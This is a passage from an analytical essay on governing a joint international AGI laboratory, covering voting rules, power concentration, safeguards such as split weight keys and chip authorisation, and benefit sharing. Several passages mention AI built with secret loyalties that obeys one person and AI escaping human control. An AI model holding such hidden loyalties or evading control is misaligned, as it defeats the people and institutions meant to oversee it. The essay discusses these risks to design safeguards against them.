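A joint laboratory would have little power to abuse if it fell behind the companies. But if it overtook them, whoever gave its AI instructions might be able to dominate every country outside the laboratory, and perhaps most of those inside it. Supporters think such domination is less likely if several governments share control than if one company or one government has it.

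Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that a company has a legitimacy problem once its decisions could affect humanity as a whole. They thought an international project would have a smaller problem, especially if its members answered to voters and came from every region of the world. But it could also be one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history, and in the worst case an oppressive government could end up with a monopoly on the technology. They saw no agreement on how to govern such a body, and doubted that existing proposals settled the question satisfactorily.

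### One shared project or several rivals

Whoever develops advanced AI has to decide whose instructions it will follow. In a company, that decision belongs to the chief executive, or to the board and the largest shareholders. Forethought argues that company law was not designed to restrain political power, and that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board or ignore it. If several governments shared control of a laboratory and one became authoritarian, the others could resist.

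Shared control makes it harder for one member to abuse the laboratory, but the same analysis implies that it also makes it harder for the rest of the world to stop the members if they abuse it together. A company is the developer least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it and has an army. Other countries can restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the strongest armies and the main chip suppliers would leave few outsiders able to do either.

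Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several and tentatively concludes that merging them would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Employees of rival companies understand the technology well enough to notice wrongdoing and have a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes each company to sell its best models, so the public has tools nearly as good as the developer's own, whereas a single project could keep its best models for itself. Fewer independent experts would also be looking for "secret loyalties", so the project's staff could more easily build an AI that seemed to serve everyone but obeyed one person when it mattered.

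A single project could reproduce some of these benefits by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by doing only the first, most expensive stage of training and leaving the rest to others. But Forethought points out that these would be matters of policy. If a monopoly broke the rules and stopped selling its best model, it wouldn't lose customers to rivals as a competing company would.

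There are also good arguments for a single project. Barnett and Scher suggest that centralising AI development may be crucial if governments are to keep their monopoly on violence, since very capable AI could give private groups military power. Each extra developer is also another place where a thief could steal the weights or researchers could lose control. Someone who thinks AI is more likely to escape human control than to help a dictator will therefore tend to prefer one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is also mostly about a project closely tied to the US government, so its argument applies fully to a joint laboratory only if the other members have little real power.

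*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread access to AI is automatically safe. Anyone who predicts that concentration will end in catastrophe should explain how the power would become harmful and why nobody could correct it. For a joint laboratory, there are at least five possible explanations:

- **The host country seizes it.** The host's police and soldiers could reach the data centres before any other member could respond. Belfield would put the allied project's computing clusters in the United States, with American security agencies guarding them. That would protect them from foreign thieves but not from the American government.
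- **The largest contributor dominates it legally.** Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), written for the US Congress, cites studies suggesting that American allies get better terms from bodies such as the World Bank, whose president has always been an American.
- **Its managers or staff capture it.** Delegates who visit a few times a year would depend on the staff to tell them what the AI can do. As AI does more of the research, a plot would also need fewer people.
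- **Its members deadlock in a crisis.** A model might start to behave dangerously while governments argued about whether to switch it off.
- **It makes one mistake that nobody else can correct.** If all the most powerful AI systems came from one laboratory, they might share a flaw, and no rival would have a comparable system to help find it or limit the damage.

Some safeguards against one of these failures make another more likely. For example, requiring every member to agree before the laboratory acts would prevent any one member from dominating it, but would also let a single member block any action.

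### Who could block what

A member can pass a decision alone if it has the required share of the votes, and can block one alone if the other members together have less than that share. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so any member with more than 15% has a veto. The United States has 16.49%, and no other country has half as much. The World Bank also requires 85% to amend the rules of its main lending arm, where the United States had 16.05% of the votes in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has let its share fall over time to make room for new members, while protecting its veto.

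In MacAskill's plan for a coalition, which Forethought published, the United States would have 52% of the votes and the eight other founders 15% between them. Suppose those eight have equal shares and other countries hold the remaining 33%, with full voting rights. The results under three voting rules would be:

| Votes needed | What the United States needs to pass a proposal | Who can block it |
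|---|---|---|
| More than half | No help | Only the United States |
| Two-thirds | Another 14.7% of the votes | The United States, or other countries with more than 33.3% between them |
| Two-thirds, plus six of the nine founders | Another 14.7%, from a group that includes at least five founders | The United States, any four other founders, or other countries with more than 33.3% between them |

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. On major decisions, the countries outside the founding group, which have about nine-tenths of the world's people, would together have 33%. That is a third of a percentage point too little to block a proposal that every founder supported. If one founder voted with them, they would have nearly 35% and could block a proposal.

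Requiring the founders' separate consent would let four of the smaller allies block any major decision, even though they would have only 7.5% of the votes. Forethought's draft of the treaty leaves out this rule, and without it they could not. Under any of the three rules, the United States could block any decision. The draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, so if the United States broke the treaty, it could block enforcement.

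A smaller American share would change this only gradually. With 40%, the cap in Intelsat's permanent agreement, the United States would need allies to pass ordinary decisions and could be outvoted if everyone else united against it, but it could still block major decisions. It would lose that veto only if its share fell to a third or less. Each reduction would make the laboratory more attractive to other countries but less attractive to the United States.

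Raising the threshold also makes it harder to decide anything. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, measures the power of IMF members by how often each one's vote would change the result if every combination of votes were equally likely. Under a simple majority, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of the votes. At 85%, it has only 2.91%, the same as Japan, because almost every large member has to agree. This measure doesn't reflect the fact that only the United States can block a decision alone at that threshold. Members' power matches their share of the votes most closely at a threshold of 58% to 60%, but at 60% only about a fifth of all possible combinations of members could pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority. Real governments don't vote at random, and close allies would agree more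 often than the measure assumes.

Small members should also check that their votes can affect decisions. Petróczy mentions that Luxembourg once had a vote in the council of what is now the European Union but no influence on the results. The other five members had four or two votes each, so any votes they cast together added up to an even number. A decision needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11, which was impossible.

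Votes don't have to be weighted by money. The International Seabed Authority divides its council into four chambers, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relies partly on conversations with language models. The chambers represent countries that consume seabed minerals, countries that invest in mining them, countries that export similar minerals, and developing countries. An important decision needs two-thirds of the whole council and a majority in each chamber. This protects every group, but the United States wanted weighted votes and never joined.

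Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests. They think quadratic voting could, in theory, solve this problem. Members could cast extra votes on the issues they cared about most, but the cost would rise with the square of the number of votes, so ten votes would cost 100 times as much as one. Quadratic voting seems a risky experiment for an organisation that might control superintelligence.

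A simpler improvement would be to require more votes to start something dangerous than to stop it. For example, training or releasing a more powerful model might require two-thirds of the votes, while any three members could order a 30-day pause. If members deadlocked, the laboratory would then wait instead of going ahead. But members could use pauses to win unrelated arguments, and a pause could let an outside competitor that was close behind catch up. Pausing also wouldn't help in an emergency that required action, such as a cyberattack by someone else's AI, so members might agree in advance on a few defensive steps that the director could take alone.

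### Safeguards beyond voting

Voting rules restrain only members that obey them. The other safeguards are meant to work when a member breaks the rules, or to make cheating easier to notice.

**Limits on the AI.** Under Forethought's draft treaty, the rules for the AI's behaviour should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. This could be the most valuable safeguard, because an AI that refused to help with a coup would deprive the plotters of their main weapon. But researchers don't yet have reliable ways to give an AI such limits or to detect a secret loyalty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that the board also set red lines on how much authority AI systems may have over the research, with more oversight as these systems speed it up. These measures would slow the research just when AI was speeding it up most.

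**Divided control of weights and chips.** MacAskill's plan would encrypt the weights and require six of the nine founders to agree to unlock them, so any four could block access, even in an emergency. Belfield describes a similar protection for training, with chips that would start a large run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Chips could also need regular signed messages to keep working, much as Bostrom suggests for data centres. Building such features into new chips would take years, and an attacker who gained control of the messages could shut the laboratory down.

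**Divided sites.** MacAskill would put half of the computing outside the United States, but admits that the Americans might not accept the plan's shared kill switches. A colleague suggested a milder version in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. If the United States seized the laboratory, its allies could destroy their chips, but the Americans would still have their own. The threat might deter a government that needed all the chips, but not one that already had an AI good enough for its purposes.

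**Outside audit.** *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and the balance of power, suggests independent oversight bodies that could compel institutions to hand over evidence. A joint laboratory would need something similar, because its immunity might protect it from ordinary courts. Auditors could catch managers who misled the members, but any auditor with access to the weights could leak them. Auditors would also be less useful against a mistake shared by the whole field. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends keeping public, private and open-source AI projects in competition, which an exclusive laboratory could not do. It could instead have two teams use different methods and try to break each other's systems, but each team would get only part of the compute.

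Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions in an allied project, after notifying or consulting the others. Allies would have influence because they could complain or leave. The United States shut Britain out after the wartime bomb project, which is a discouraging precedent. A threat to leave is strongest while the laboratory still needs the member's money, scientists or chips, and weakest once it has built what it set out to build. Members could ask for assets they would keep if they left, such as their own data centres and a copy of an older model, though a departing member could use these to start a rival project.

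The draft treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This would stop the founders from fixing the world's government permanently in a hurried deal. But the allies might have lost bargaining power by then, which Intelsat's European members had not.

The safeguards that don't depend on a vote seem the most important for an American-led laboratory, because the United States could win or block so many votes. These are also the safeguards the United States is least likely to accept.

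### Whose common good?

A treaty can commit a laboratory to the common good, but somebody has to decide what that means when interests conflict. The same model might help a poor country's farmers and put its call centres out of business. If governments make these decisions, people who have no government taking part have to trust the governments that do.

In Forethought's design, only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the governing board. Even India, the world's most populous country, would get only about 0.9% of the equity from the 10% reserved for countries in good standing, so it would have no seat unless it bought more.

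A joint laboratory could also share control the way Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does. According to Forethought, Gavi's board has five seats for developing countries and five for donor countries, as well as seats for civil society, researchers and the vaccine industry. But Gavi's donors don't fear that vaccines will make another member more powerful than they are, and the United States would probably not agree to split seats equally in a laboratory that could affect its security.

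A harder question is whether autocracies should have a vote. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A laboratory run by democracies would leave nearly all of them unrepresented. Supporters reply that giving an autocrat a vote does not give the people a say, and may help keep the autocrat in power. They can also point to reports, listed by the Congressional Research Service, that Chinese officials blocked a World Bank study recommending reform of China's state-owned companies and pressed the Bank's staff to improve the country's rating in an important publication.

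But those left out may build their own institution. China's share of the world economy grew from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, yet it has only about 6% of the votes at the IMF. Frustration with such voting shares was one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes and the United States is not a member. A second institution does little harm in development banking, but a second AI laboratory would restart the race.

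A rule that admits only democracies also needs someone to decide when a member has stopped being one. If that decision required two-thirds of the votes, a member with 52% could block a ruling against itself.

It may be better to separate safety from the other decisions. Autocracies could have inspectors on site and, together with other countries, the right to demand a short pause, but no vote on the AI's values or uses. This would give them some protection against a surprise attack without giving them control over anyone else. A government trying to catch up would be tempted to demand pauses, so the treaty would have to limit how often it could.

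### Income, access and control

Besides the argument that everyone bears some of the risk, Sastry and colleagues mention another reason to share the benefits widely: people all over the world wrote the material that developers use to train AI. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, calls the global South "incredibly vulnerable" to the centralisation of AI resources in the North, because countries with those resources can act and respond much faster.

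Income is the easiest benefit to share. Suppose the laboratory in MacAskill's plan made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid it all out. The reserved 10% would be $100 billion, with half divided equally among countries and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, each would get roughly $260 million, plus about $6 per resident. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would receive more than $26,000 per person, while India would receive a little over $6 per person. Dividing everything by population would be much fairer to individuals, but each would still get only about $12 a year. The payments would change lives only if AI made the laboratory many times richer.

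Access to the models could be worth more, because people could use them to teach, treat patients or start businesses. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could offer its models online in every participating country, or transfer them to licensed organisations that would adapt them to local needs. The second option would give a country more independence, but each licensed organisation would need extremely good security. Sending chips to poor countries would often achieve little, because many lack the electricity and water for large data centres. In the short term, reserving some existing computing capacity for these countries at a subsidised price would probably help more.

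Giving a country money or access to the model would not protect it from the laboratory, which could stop the payments, raise its prices or change how the model behaves. Forethought's draft treaty promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, but only if they are in good standing. The members would decide which countries are in good standing by a two-thirds vote, and countries outside the founding group could not block that decision even if they all voted together. If the founders agreed, they could take away a country's income, its access and the promise to respect its sovereignty in one vote.

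Poorer countries therefore need at least enough control to defend their other benefits, though they might not need a say in how the laboratory trains its models. The treaty could make payments automatic, let an independent court decide who was in good standing, and require a majority of the non-founding countries to approve any change to those rules. The founders would lose some of their power to punish countries that built dangerous AI, because a court would take longer than a vote. But they could keep the power to suspend chip sales immediately while the court heard the case.
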